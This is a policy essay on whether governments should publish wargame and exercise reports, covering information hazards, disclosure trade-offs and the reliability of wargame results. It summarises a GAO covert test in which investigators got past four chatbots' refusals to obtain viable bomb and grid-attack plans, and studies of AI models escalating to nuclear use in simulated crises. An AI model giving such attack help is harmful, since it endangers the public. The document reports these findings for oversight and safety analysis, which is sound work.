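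A month earlier, the Commissioner had rejected similar arguments and ordered the health department to release the briefing papers on triage and social care. She treated the minutes differently because the players had produced them "in the heat of battle", whereas NHS England had completed the papers after the exercise, with time to reflect. She described the minutes as relatively mundane, but thought that players in an extreme scenario should be free to propose extreme measures. She was also satisfied that the published Cygnus report already covered the issues raised in the minutes. Her decision on the minutes is therefore a much better precedent for withholding a transcript than for withholding the only report of an exercise.

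The dispute depended on whether players behave differently when they expect publication, but both sides offered only predictions, so the size of the effect is still a guess. A researcher could test the predictions by running the same game with two similar groups of officials, telling only one group that a transcript would be published, and comparing the options each group considered.

Some indirect evidence suggests that secrecy does not guarantee candour. Jeremy Hunt reportedly refused to decide whether to turn off ventilators in Cygnus, although the exercise was confidential. Defence officials also told GAO that organisations running games for their superiors may bias the results to avoid embarrassing them or contradicting senior leaders. The public would rarely see the results of these games. Players and organisers evidently worry about their employers as well as newspapers, though publication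 could still make them more cautious.

The usual way to protect players is non-attribution. This works well in RAND's games, where a remark could have come from any of several analysts, but badly for people who hold unique offices. If a report described "the health secretary" declining to decide, without naming Hunt, every reader would still know who was meant.

In such cases, the organisers could report that the meeting reached no decision on ventilators without saying who objected. They should be more reluctant to hide the names of organisations. Concealing which bodies had left the hospitals waiting in a report on Heron would not help individuals speak candidly, and legislators would not know which body to ask for an explanation.

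### Offence to allies and rivals

A scenario may suggest that an ally would break a promise or that a rival is preparing an attack. Foreign diplomats can dismiss this as speculation when it comes from a research institute, but less easily when it comes from a ministry, especially if ministers played themselves and agreed on how to retaliate. This is a serious problem for AI exercises because many plausible scenarios involve China or an American company.

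Britain kept its entire report on Exercise Alice, a coronavirus exercise, secret for more than five years to protect material that it could have removed at the start. The government eventually released the report with some passages removed, and a requester asked for the missing text. In January 2023, the ICO allowed the health department to withhold it, accepting the department's arguments about international relations and a separate exemption for health and safety. The public could still read the exercise's 12 actions.

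Designers can also invent a country, much as Silent Horizon used an invented alliance. This makes the results easier to publish, but it may defeat the purpose of a game about a particular state. For example, players who must predict how China would respond to a request for help need to know that the country is China.

Secrecy can alarm a rival too. In autumn 1983, NATO held the Autumn Forge manoeuvres, which included Able Archer 83, a rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon presented Autumn Forge as simply a large military exercise. But the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was nearly certain that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear strike, and the manoeuvres seemed to confirm some of his fears, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Center reported in 2013 that newly declassified documents were giving Americans the details for the first time.

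Publishing NATO's nuclear procedures in 1983 would have done little to reassure Andropov, and historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The declassified files show what kind of information the secrecy protected. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) quotes this line from the records: "Blue's use of nuclear weapons did not stop Orange's aggression." Blue was NATO and Orange its opponent. The exercise was largely scripted, so this was not evidence of what the Soviet Union would have done. But NATO had good reason not to tell Moscow, or its own citizens, that its rehearsal assumed using nuclear weapons might fail to stop an invasion. By 2013, the Warsaw Pact had been gone for more than twenty years, so that reason no longer applied.

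### Unfinished policy

Exercises often produce half-formed proposals. If a ministry published every option its players had considered, ministers might have to defend or reject each one before anyone had worked out what it would cost. They might also drop a sensible but unpopular idea too early. Departments therefore ask for space, as the Cabinet Office put it, to explore the lessons before deciding what to do.

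The argument is reasonable for a few months after an exercise but weakens with time. The health department was still withholding the two briefing papers more than four years after Cygnus. Leigh Day's *Information Commissioner orders DHSC to disclose pandemic surge planning documents* (2021) quotes the Commissioner's view that doctors who must choose between patients need a clear framework, and that the public must have had a chance to debate it. By her reasoning, a triage policy kept from the public is incomplete, because patients have to believe it is fair.

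The same reasoning would apply to an AI exercise in which officials had to decide whose systems to restore first. It is weaker for a draft order telling one agency to call another, because few people outside the two agencies would want to debate it.

The ICO's *Public Health England* (2021), a decision in another Cygnus case, was issued on 17 June, the same day the Commissioner ordered the department to release the papers. But it allowed the agency to withhold information about how organisations had responded to the exercise's findings, because release would prejudice the conduct of public affairs. That information may well include frank comments on unfinished work, but it is also what outsiders most need to tell whether anyone has acted on the findings. A published action plan would meet much of that need while keeping the comments private.

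### Public alarm and embarrassment

Officials sometimes fear that people will mistake a scenario for a forecast or lose confidence in the government. Public Health England resisted releasing the Alice report because it might cause "unnecessary heightened public concern" and damage confidence in the response to COVID-19. A report on another deadly coronavirus could indeed have frightened people during the pandemic or given them a reason to ignore official advice.

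But fear of alarm cannot explain all of the agency's refusals. It also initially withheld Exercise Pica, a 2018 study of how family doctors would cope with severe influenza, which it later described as reassuring. Silence doesn't necessarily keep people calm, either. In the Mythos dispute, the senator's more frightening version reached the public first, and the NSA left it to an unnamed official to correct him. A government worried about alarm could instead publish the results and explain plainly how unlikely the scenario is and what has changed since the exercise.

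Neither country's law exempts information just because it is embarrassing, so an official who wants to avoid embarrassment must cite another reason. This makes the motive hard to prove, and an embarrassing document may also be dangerous. Cyber Storm had a harmless incident that an organiser might prefer to keep quiet. Schneier's *Cyber Storm Details* points out that overzealous players attacked the computers running the game, and the organisers had to send everyone an urgent email telling them to stop.

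The best argument for sparing individuals embarrassment is that a minister who expects humiliation may refuse to commission a demanding exercise at all. It cannot justify hiding an institution's failures, because the exercise is meant to expose them.

### Spoiling the scenario

Organisers who want to reuse a scenario have to keep its surprises secret. Anyone who had read the report on RAND's robot insurgency game would know from the start who was behind the attacks, so RAND would learn little from their advice about how officials behave when they are uncertain. Replacing the scenario after each session would avoid this problem, but it would make groups harder to compare.

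RAND avoided this problem by finishing its four runs before it published. A ministry could do the same, or change the culprit and the order of events for later players. If it plans to use a scenario for several years, it can publish the weaknesses and recommendations first and withhold the injects (the events introduced during the game) until the last session is over. A hospital could still learn from the early release that nobody has the power to order a shutdown, even if it doesn't know how the game ended.

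### Whole reports and parts of reports

Only a few of these reasons can justify withholding a whole report, usually for a limited time. One is that the analysis depends so heavily on classified information that removing it would make the report unintelligible, as might happen with a game about a specific military operation. Another is that any useful description would reveal a serious, unrepaired weakness to attackers. In both cases, the ministry could still disclose that the exercise took place and give the full report to an inspector with the necessary clearance.

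The other legitimate reasons support removing particular material. Organisers can cut passages about a foreign state, leave out transcripts and personal names, and hold back undecided options for a few months and the injects until the final run. Fear of causing alarm may justify adding an explanation to a report but seldom justifies removing anything, and embarrassment justifies neither. In a July 2021 letter to the health secretary, which Cygnus Reports (2021) published, Qureshi proposed that the government be open about pandemic exercises unless there was a "defined unequivocal risk to national security". That exception would be too narrow for AI exercises, since it would not cover a private hospital's technical weaknesses or the players' personal remarks, but requiring officials to define the risk is sensible.

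British officials have divided an exercise report before, though not according to risk. According to internal advice released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they split the Cygnus report into a 14-page main document and four annexes. They gave participants all of it, but shared only the main document, retitled "Summary Version", with local organisations through a restricted website. The annexes contained participants' feedback, which officials had some reason to protect, but also the details of the 22 lessons, which local organisations would have needed in order to act on those lessons.

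## Could a published misuse scenario help an attacker?

A published report on Exercise Heron, the invented attack on hospital booking systems, could give criminals the idea for an attack, show them which hospitals would take longest to recover, or persuade them to target hospitals instead of banks. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) treats these as separate risks. Organisers should too, because deleting a list of hospitals from the report would address only the second.

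### Ideas, data and attention

An idea hazard exists when a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough, because others will then try harder to do it themselves. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective idea or fact, even one that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find an effective one, so singling out the best shortens the search.

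After-action reports nearly always contain ideas for attacks and draw attention to them, but they seldom need to include the data for carrying one out. FEMA expects the reports to deal mostly with the responders. The technical data are in the briefing material, which organisers can keep out of the report.

Weaknesses in the response are harder to publish safely, because the details that would help an attacker can be the same ones policymakers need. If a report reveals that hospitals waited nine hours for an instruction, a criminal learns roughly how long he would have before anyone interfered, but a legislator needs the same figure to understand why the missing instruction matters.

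Attention is the most difficult of the three hazards for anyone who runs wargames. Bostrom observes that the more closely defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A good wargame focuses on those vulnerabilities. A vague one would be safer to publish, but hardly anyone would learn from it.

Secrecy can also attract attention, because an adversary who discovers that a government is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious information hazards are, and he thinks the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. His categories help an editor identify risky material, but the decision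 to publish also depends on what defenders would do with that material.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to weigh whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and critics replied that openness would help those building defences. Shevlane and Dafoe think either side could be right, depending on the field. Most of the factors they list also apply to wargame reports.

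Publishing a scenario helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Criminals already know that hospitals depend on their computers, so Heron's premise would add little. They are much less likely to know about the nine-hour wait, which the ministry discovered only by running the exercise.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a popular version of this argument, that publication is harmless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone in a field reasoned this way, everyone would publish. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. For an AI governance body, this means choosing a rule that it would be content for other governments to apply to their own exercises.

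To use a published scenario, attackers must also find it, understand it, and have the other skills and equipment the attack requires. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A foreign intelligence service may already have found Heron's weaknesses, and an amateur probably couldn't exploit them, but a moderately competent criminal group, like the one in the scenario, could gain a lot.

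Defenders gain little from publication if they already knew about the problem. If they didn't, the benefit depends on how many more people will start working on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A remedy that one office can impose spreads much faster than one that thousands of people must each adopt. In Heron, the ministry could issue a single rule on who orders a shutdown, if it has the legal power. Replacing old booking software would require a separate decision and budget in every hospital.

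Shevlane and Dafoe also summarise work by Shapiro and Siegel on whether governments should publish weaknesses that terrorists could use, for instance in commercial nuclear power plants. The answer depended on how likely the terrorists were to know about the weaknesses already, and on whether the government could use publication to get them fixed. A government with Britain's record after Exercise Cygnus could not be confident of fixing them.

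### Software flaws, master keys and viruses

Computer security has the best-developed practice for publishing dangerous information, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it, waits while the company writes a repair, or "patch", and then publishes. One of the people who rebuilt GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay before publication is often only about a month. Coordinated disclosure works because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

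Biology lacks most of these advantages. If a scientist publishes a method that helps people make a dangerous virus, others can read it the same day, but a vaccine may take years or never arrive. Researchers still have no vaccine for HIV. Publication makes more sense when researchers could respond to the warning by developing an effective treatment in a reasonable time.

In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices, hotels and apartment buildings use. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up the master key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had applied the normal practice of his own field to locks, which, unlike software, can't be fixed by sending out a patch.

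Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI misuse is often more like the locks than the software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public oversight, which might outweigh the harm.

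Their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to wargames. A research paper may give readers a new capability, whereas an after-action report mainly describes how officials coped with a capability the scenario assumed. The balance can also differ between findings from the same exercise.

| Finding in Exercise Heron | Would attackers know it anyway? | How fast could defenders act? | Who gains more from early publication? |
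|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals cannot work for long without their booking systems | Almost certainly | Days, for paper lists; years, for new systems | Defenders |
| A public warning that names faulty software guides attackers to unrepaired hospitals | Probably | Days, if officials warn the hospitals first | Defenders |
| Nobody knows who may order a shutdown | Probably not | Weeks, for a new rule; longer, for a new law | Attackers, until the ministry makes the rule |
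| Certain named hospitals take longest to recover | Probably not | Months or years | Attackers |

The ministry could follow the software researchers and publish the missing shutdown order after the repair. But the researcher who finds a software flaw is often an outsider, who can publish if the company does nothing. When a ministry finds a flaw in its own arrangements, there may be no outsider to publish it if the ministry does nothing.

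The ministry could privately tell each hospital that is slow to make repairs about its own weakness, and never publish a list of these hospitals. But it could not keep a general warning to several hundred hospitals secret for long, so it would do better to write the warning on the assumption that criminals will read it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much repairs must help to offset the extra attacks that publication inspires. Suppose criminals attempt an attack like Heron's 0.10 times a year, or once a decade, and half of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 a year, or one every twenty years. Publishing the exercise gives a few more people the idea, and attempts rise to 0.11 a year. It also prompts hospitals and officials to make repairs, which lower the share of attempts that succeed.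 That share must fall below about 45% for publication to reduce the expected number of successful attacks.

| Case | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Publication, thorough repairs | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.044 |
| Publication, few repairs | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.053 |

Publication breaks even when the success rate falls to 0.050 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.455. Repairs must therefore cut the success rate by about 9 per cent to offset a 10 per cent rise in attempts. If publication doubled the number of attempts, repairs would have to halve the success rate.

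This calculation does not account for the delay before repairs. Criminals can read a report on the day it comes out, while repairs may take, say, two years. Until then, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.11 × 0.50 = 0.055 a year, which adds 0.010 over the two years compared with no publication. Thorough repairs then prevent 0.006 attacks a year compared with no publication, so offsetting the extra attacks takes another 20 months. Publishing after the repairs would avoid the extra attacks, but only if officials made the repairs without the pressure of publication.

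It also compares publication only with doing nothing, but the ministry could instead send the findings to hospitals in confidence. If that left attempts at 0.10 and lowered the success rate to 0.43, the expected figure would be 0.043, slightly lower than for publication with thorough repairs. On these numbers, supporters of publication would have to show that confidential sharing leaves the success rate above 0.44. They might be able to, because a confidential report may not reach everyone who needs it, as the Cygnus report did not reach private care homes.

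The extra attackers may be less skilled than the existing ones, since they needed a government report to get the idea, and so may fail more often. Or the report may make every attacker better informed, which would raise the success rate before any repairs lower it. Criminals whom the repairs keep out of hospitals may attack schools instead. The sum also counts all successful attacks equally, though one may do far more damage than another.

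Whether a published scenario would help an attacker is separate from benefits and harms that have nothing to do with attackers, such as better-informed voters or more cautious players. Some evidence from outside wargaming suggests that publication makes people more cautious. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found signs that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would be published. In a loss-of-control crisis, the adversary would be an AI system, and it too might have studied the government's published response plans.

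Nobody has measured the attempt rate or the success rate for a scenario like Heron's, so no one should use the table to decide a real case. It is useful for getting people on both sides to state their assumptions. An official who wants to withhold a report should have some idea how many more attacks publishing it would provoke, and a campaigner who wants it released should be able to name the repairs that would follow.

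### GAO's tests of four AI chatbots

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on 18 November 2026, gives some evidence of how much attackers can find out without a published wargame. Investigators at GAO, Congress's auditor, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most popular AI chatbots, to obtain information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

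Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI, and GAO ran a technical test rather than a wargame. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO chose four platforms using survey and web traffic data. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. In spring 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users without telling the companies. All four platforms showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but the investigators got what they wanted from each in less than 12 hours. They then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

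GAO judged the plans largely viable but did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date that did not match the intended event.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that GAO had not tested what the same investigators could have found without a chatbot, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). This is a serious objection. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not always distinguish these from ChatGPT's answers. GAO accepted that it had run too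 few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the platforms. The companies say they have strengthened their products since the spring. OpenAI put the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals, though nobody outside the company has verified that.

Other testers have obtained similar help. In a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, eight of ten leading chatbots assisted would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

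GAO's 61-page report names the four platforms, describes the kinds of attack and includes the companies' replies. It withholds the investigators' prompts, their methods of getting past the safeguards, the attack instructions, and which platform produced which plan. GAO feared that others could use the prompts and methods to repeat the experiment. In Bostrom's terms, it withheld the data but published the idea, along with proof that it works, and newspapers drew attention to it. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, on the "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all. He thought that staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

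Publication brought a quick political response. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. However, a hearing would not itself fix the problem, and GAO made no recommendations.

Withholding the methods made fixes harder for at least one company. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes an October letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO had shared some material privately, discussing more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. But software researchers normally give the maker everything it needs to fix a flaw before telling the public, and about half a year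 after the tests, Anthropic was still asking for more detail.

GAO's findings give wargame organisers less reason to hide a scenario's general outline, because a determined person can probably get a more detailed plan from a chatbot. The findings also give organisers more reason to protect technical data. A reader who could not have understood a hospital's recovery figures without help might now ask a chatbot to explain them, which would bring less skilled attackers into the Goldilocks zone. A chatbot has no access to figures that exist only in the ministry's briefing papers unless someone publishes or leaks them.

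## How reliable are wargame results, and how are they misread?

The players in Exercise Heron discovered that no plan named anyone to order hospital systems offline. A sceptic can check that finding by reading the plans, without trusting the game. The nine-hour wait is less reliable because it depended on who was in the room and how fast the controllers ran the clock. In a real attack, the hospitals might wait one hour or thirty.

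Wargames are best at exposing existing problems, such as an unassigned power, a missing plan, or a disagreement between two agencies that thought they agreed, and one session can be enough to do this. But a game can't show how likely the attack is, because the designer decides when it happens. It also can't establish how a real cabinet would act. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to draw out and examine human judgement under pressure. They think players' reasons are as valuable as their decisions, especially when organisers run a game only once or twice.

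### Where the errors come from

Most organisers can run a game only a few times. In all four runs of RAND's robot insurgency game, players doubted that the government could switch off infected machines. If each group had only a 47 per cent chance of reaching that view, four groups in a row would still all reach it about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), which is the usual cutoff for ruling out coincidence. Four unanimous runs therefore can't rule out that half of all groups would not share that doubt. Even a precise figure would only describe how groups play that scenario, not how governments would act in a crisis.

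In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) complain that small runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming. Most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance or run enough baseline games for comparison.

The designer's choices can determine the result before anyone plays, as the assumed rate of smallpox transmission largely did in Dark Winter. Giving players a menu of options has a similar effect, because they rarely choose anything outside it.

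An umpire can change the result with a single ruling. In Heron, two hospitals lose their appointment systems, and a separate coin toss decides whether each recovers within two days. The chance that both recover and the crisis ends is one in four. If that happens but the umpire finds it implausible and overrules one of the tosses, the ministers face a continuing emergency, and the report may contain a finding it otherwise wouldn't.

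Players also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson think games give people a strong bias towards action that doesn't match reality. Someone who has given up an afternoon to play a minister wants to do something, whereas a real minister may prefer to wait for better information. The opposite can happen when officials play themselves. In Exercise Cygnus, Jeremy Hunt reportedly refused to make a decision about ventilators.

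Most players are imitating someone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to develop advanced AI, even American players found it hard to switch between portraying presidents of different parties. An American analyst's portrayal of the Chinese leadership probably deserves still less confidence.

### Games run as experiments

Some of these errors matter less if the organisers randomly assign players to two groups and run the same game with both, changing one fact for one group. The designer's assumptions then affect both groups equally, so a difference between the groups can still be informative.

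The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tried this in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. Their briefings were identical except that only one of the two groups learned how Purple's military used AI. Over three rounds, Purple escalated from a crisis to limited missile strikes on Orange, and then to widespread conventional attacks on Orange and Green.

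CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found no statistically significant difference between players who knew little about Purple's AI and players who knew more in five of six comparisons. The two groups did not differ clearly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures, in how forceful those measures were, or in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack. They also gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in the second and third rounds. But when facing widespread attacks in the third round, the players who knew less chose stronger conventional retaliation.

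That finding is plausible, since people who can't tell what an opponent intends may use more force to be safe. But six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶). The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

The five negative results are equally fragile, because 29 people are too few to reveal a modest effect. In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest measures ten times, compared with four in the other group. CSIS thought this pattern might matter, although the average force of the responses did not differ significantly between the groups. CSIS's statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own" therefore goes well beyond the data. CSIS acknowledged that it needed more observations, more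 varied levels of AI capability, and players from outside the United States.

A larger study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US President on a confrontation near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats. In the first of two moves, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. The second move began after the President had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

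Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but China's behaviour did. This casts some doubt on the assumption that officials will trust an accurate weapon more than an inaccurate one, but it is not conclusive. Three factors with two settings each make eight combinations, so there were only about six teams for each, and the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

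Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they chose. Those models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the results are a clear reason not to treat a model's decisions as a forecast of a minister's.

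Both experiments gained control by giving up some of the interaction that defines a wargame. CSIS fixed Purple's moves in advance, and in the 2024 study a team's first decision had no effect on the situation it faced next. The players were closer to survey respondents reacting to an unfolding story. This design suits narrow questions, such as whether officials retaliate harder when they know less about an adversary. A ministry that wants to discover which needed powers nobody holds would do better with free play, where players can try something the designer did not expect.

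### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sponsors have reasons to want a particular result. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command used to test its own concepts for future warfare. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites, according to an Army Times article quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

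Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. Early in the exercise, his side sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack, and the controllers refloated the ships and carried on. They had a reasonable case for continuing, since thousands of people had come to train. But the controllers also restricted what Van Riper's side could do afterward. The Army Times published his complaint on 16 August, the day after the exercise ended. He said that the exercise "was almost entirely scripted" and that the command had rigged it to make its concepts appear to work.

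According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command's own after-action review acknowledged that the organisers had constrained free play so that the American side would win. A constrained exercise can still train people, but it can't show that the winning side's methods work, which was what the command wanted to know.

An angry participant made the problem public, and official documents followed slowly. According to the National Security Archive (2024), an institute that collects declassified documents, a researcher there asked for the exercise's post-mortem in 2013. The Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it. The researcher, by then at *The Washington Post*, thought the post-mortem's findings foreshadowed the difficulties American forces met in Iraq from 2003.

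The secrecy did not protect the command either. *Six Rules for Wargaming*, a *War on the Rocks* article co-written by a member of Van Riper's team, says that the command's credibility never recovered and that teachers still use the exercise as an example of how not to run a wargame. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) calls the exercise corrupted. Much of the public criticism came from the opposing force or relied on its complaint, and a prompt official account would have given readers both sides while the details were fresh.

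Even a short log of the controllers' interventions would have let readers discount the American victory and still learn from the surprise attack. The attack happened before the controllers stepped in and was probably the most informative event of the exercise.

### Kenneth Payne's nuclear games and the 95 per cent

Full publication doesn't guarantee that people will read the results correctly. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, released *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which AI models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. It had 30 options, from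 complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

A figure of 95 per cent dominated the coverage, but reports attached it to different events. The headline of a King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), referred to threats and alerts. Further down, Payne said that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". Axios reported in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and concluded that "AI likes nukes (for now)". Live Science ran a similar headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, but noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

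Both figures are in Payne's paper, along with several less dramatic ones.

| What Payne counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side made a nuclear signal | 100% |
| Games in which both sides did | 95% |
| Games in which at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 95% |
| How often each model reached that level | Claude 86%; Gemini 79%; GPT-5.2 64% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | Three times: one by Gemini's choice, two by simulated accident |

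The percentage of games that reached tactical use is higher than the percentage for any one model because a game counts if either player reaches it. Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats, and about three-quarters of the players reached tactical use. If two players each have an independent 76 per cent chance of doing so, at least one will in about 94 per cent of games (1 − 0.24²).

The threshold for tactical nuclear use is also ambiguous. Payne gave every option a score, hidden from the models, and counted a score of 450 or more as tactical nuclear use. A limited nuclear strike scores 450, but threats to destroy the enemy's cities score 850 and 950, so the count may include players who only made threats.

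Axios also reported that opponents backed down a quarter of the time after an enemy "used nuclear weapons". In Payne's paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For tactical nuclear use or above, he gives 18 per cent in one passage and 14 per cent in another.

The rules gave the models good reason to escalate. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would make allies defect, and another that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". An accident could also raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. In both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars, this rule turned a lesser choice into an all-out attack. Payne finds it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making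 concessions, but under these rules a concession usually meant losing ground.

The rules don't fully explain how the models behaved. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne reasonably concludes that a model which seems restrained in one test may not be in another. He acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

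Panda and Reddie published their reply to Payne in April in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. They called his work thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most of the headlines. But they consider it a category error to believe that such games reveal how a nuclear crisis between people would unfold, because models playing wargames provide evidence about models. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. They also misreported one result, writing that at least one side had made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, when the correct figure was all of them.

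League and Dawson offered a different explanation in September. In their game, AI players controlling two nuclear powers settled a border crisis without using nuclear weapons, and did so again when one side received extra tactical weapons. Players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal a model is given may matter more than its disposition. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move instead of choosing from Payne's list, so they admit they don't know which difference mattered.

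Payne published his scenarios, rules, code and results, so researchers can settle this by rerunning his games with different goals and rewards. The press release gives both 95 per cent figures but not the scoring behind them, so anyone who read only the release could not know that threats to destroy cities score above the level for tactical use.

### Claims that Event 201 and Exercise Pegasus were plans

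Some people misread exercises as evidence that officials or organisers knew a disaster was coming, or even planned it. After the outbreak in Wuhan, claims spread online that the organisers of Event 201, a New York exercise about a fictional coronavirus, had predicted or even planned COVID-19. People sharing them pointed to the exercise's timing, the 65 million deaths in its scenario and the Gates Foundation's role as a co-host. In January 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that the scenario was not a prediction and that the center did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. Similar claims circulated about Exercise Pegasus, the British government's 2025 pandemic exercise, which some people took as preparation for a pandemic that officials knew was coming.

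The timing of Event 201 is weak evidence that COVID-19 was planned. Pandemic exercises had become so frequent that any pandemic would probably have started soon after one, and many designers choose a respiratory virus because it is the most obvious threat. The scenario doesn't fit a plan for COVID-19 either, since its fictional virus spread from pigs to farmers in Brazil.

Anyone can check those details because the organisers streamed the event and put the scenario online. But the death toll that the claims relied on came from the same published material. Officials played Pegasus in private, and it also attracted suspicion. Two cases can't show whether publishing more or less encourages such claims, particularly when a real pandemic followed one of the exercises within months. Nobody seems to have measured how the amount organisers release affects belief in the claims, so the evidence on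 either side is anecdotal.

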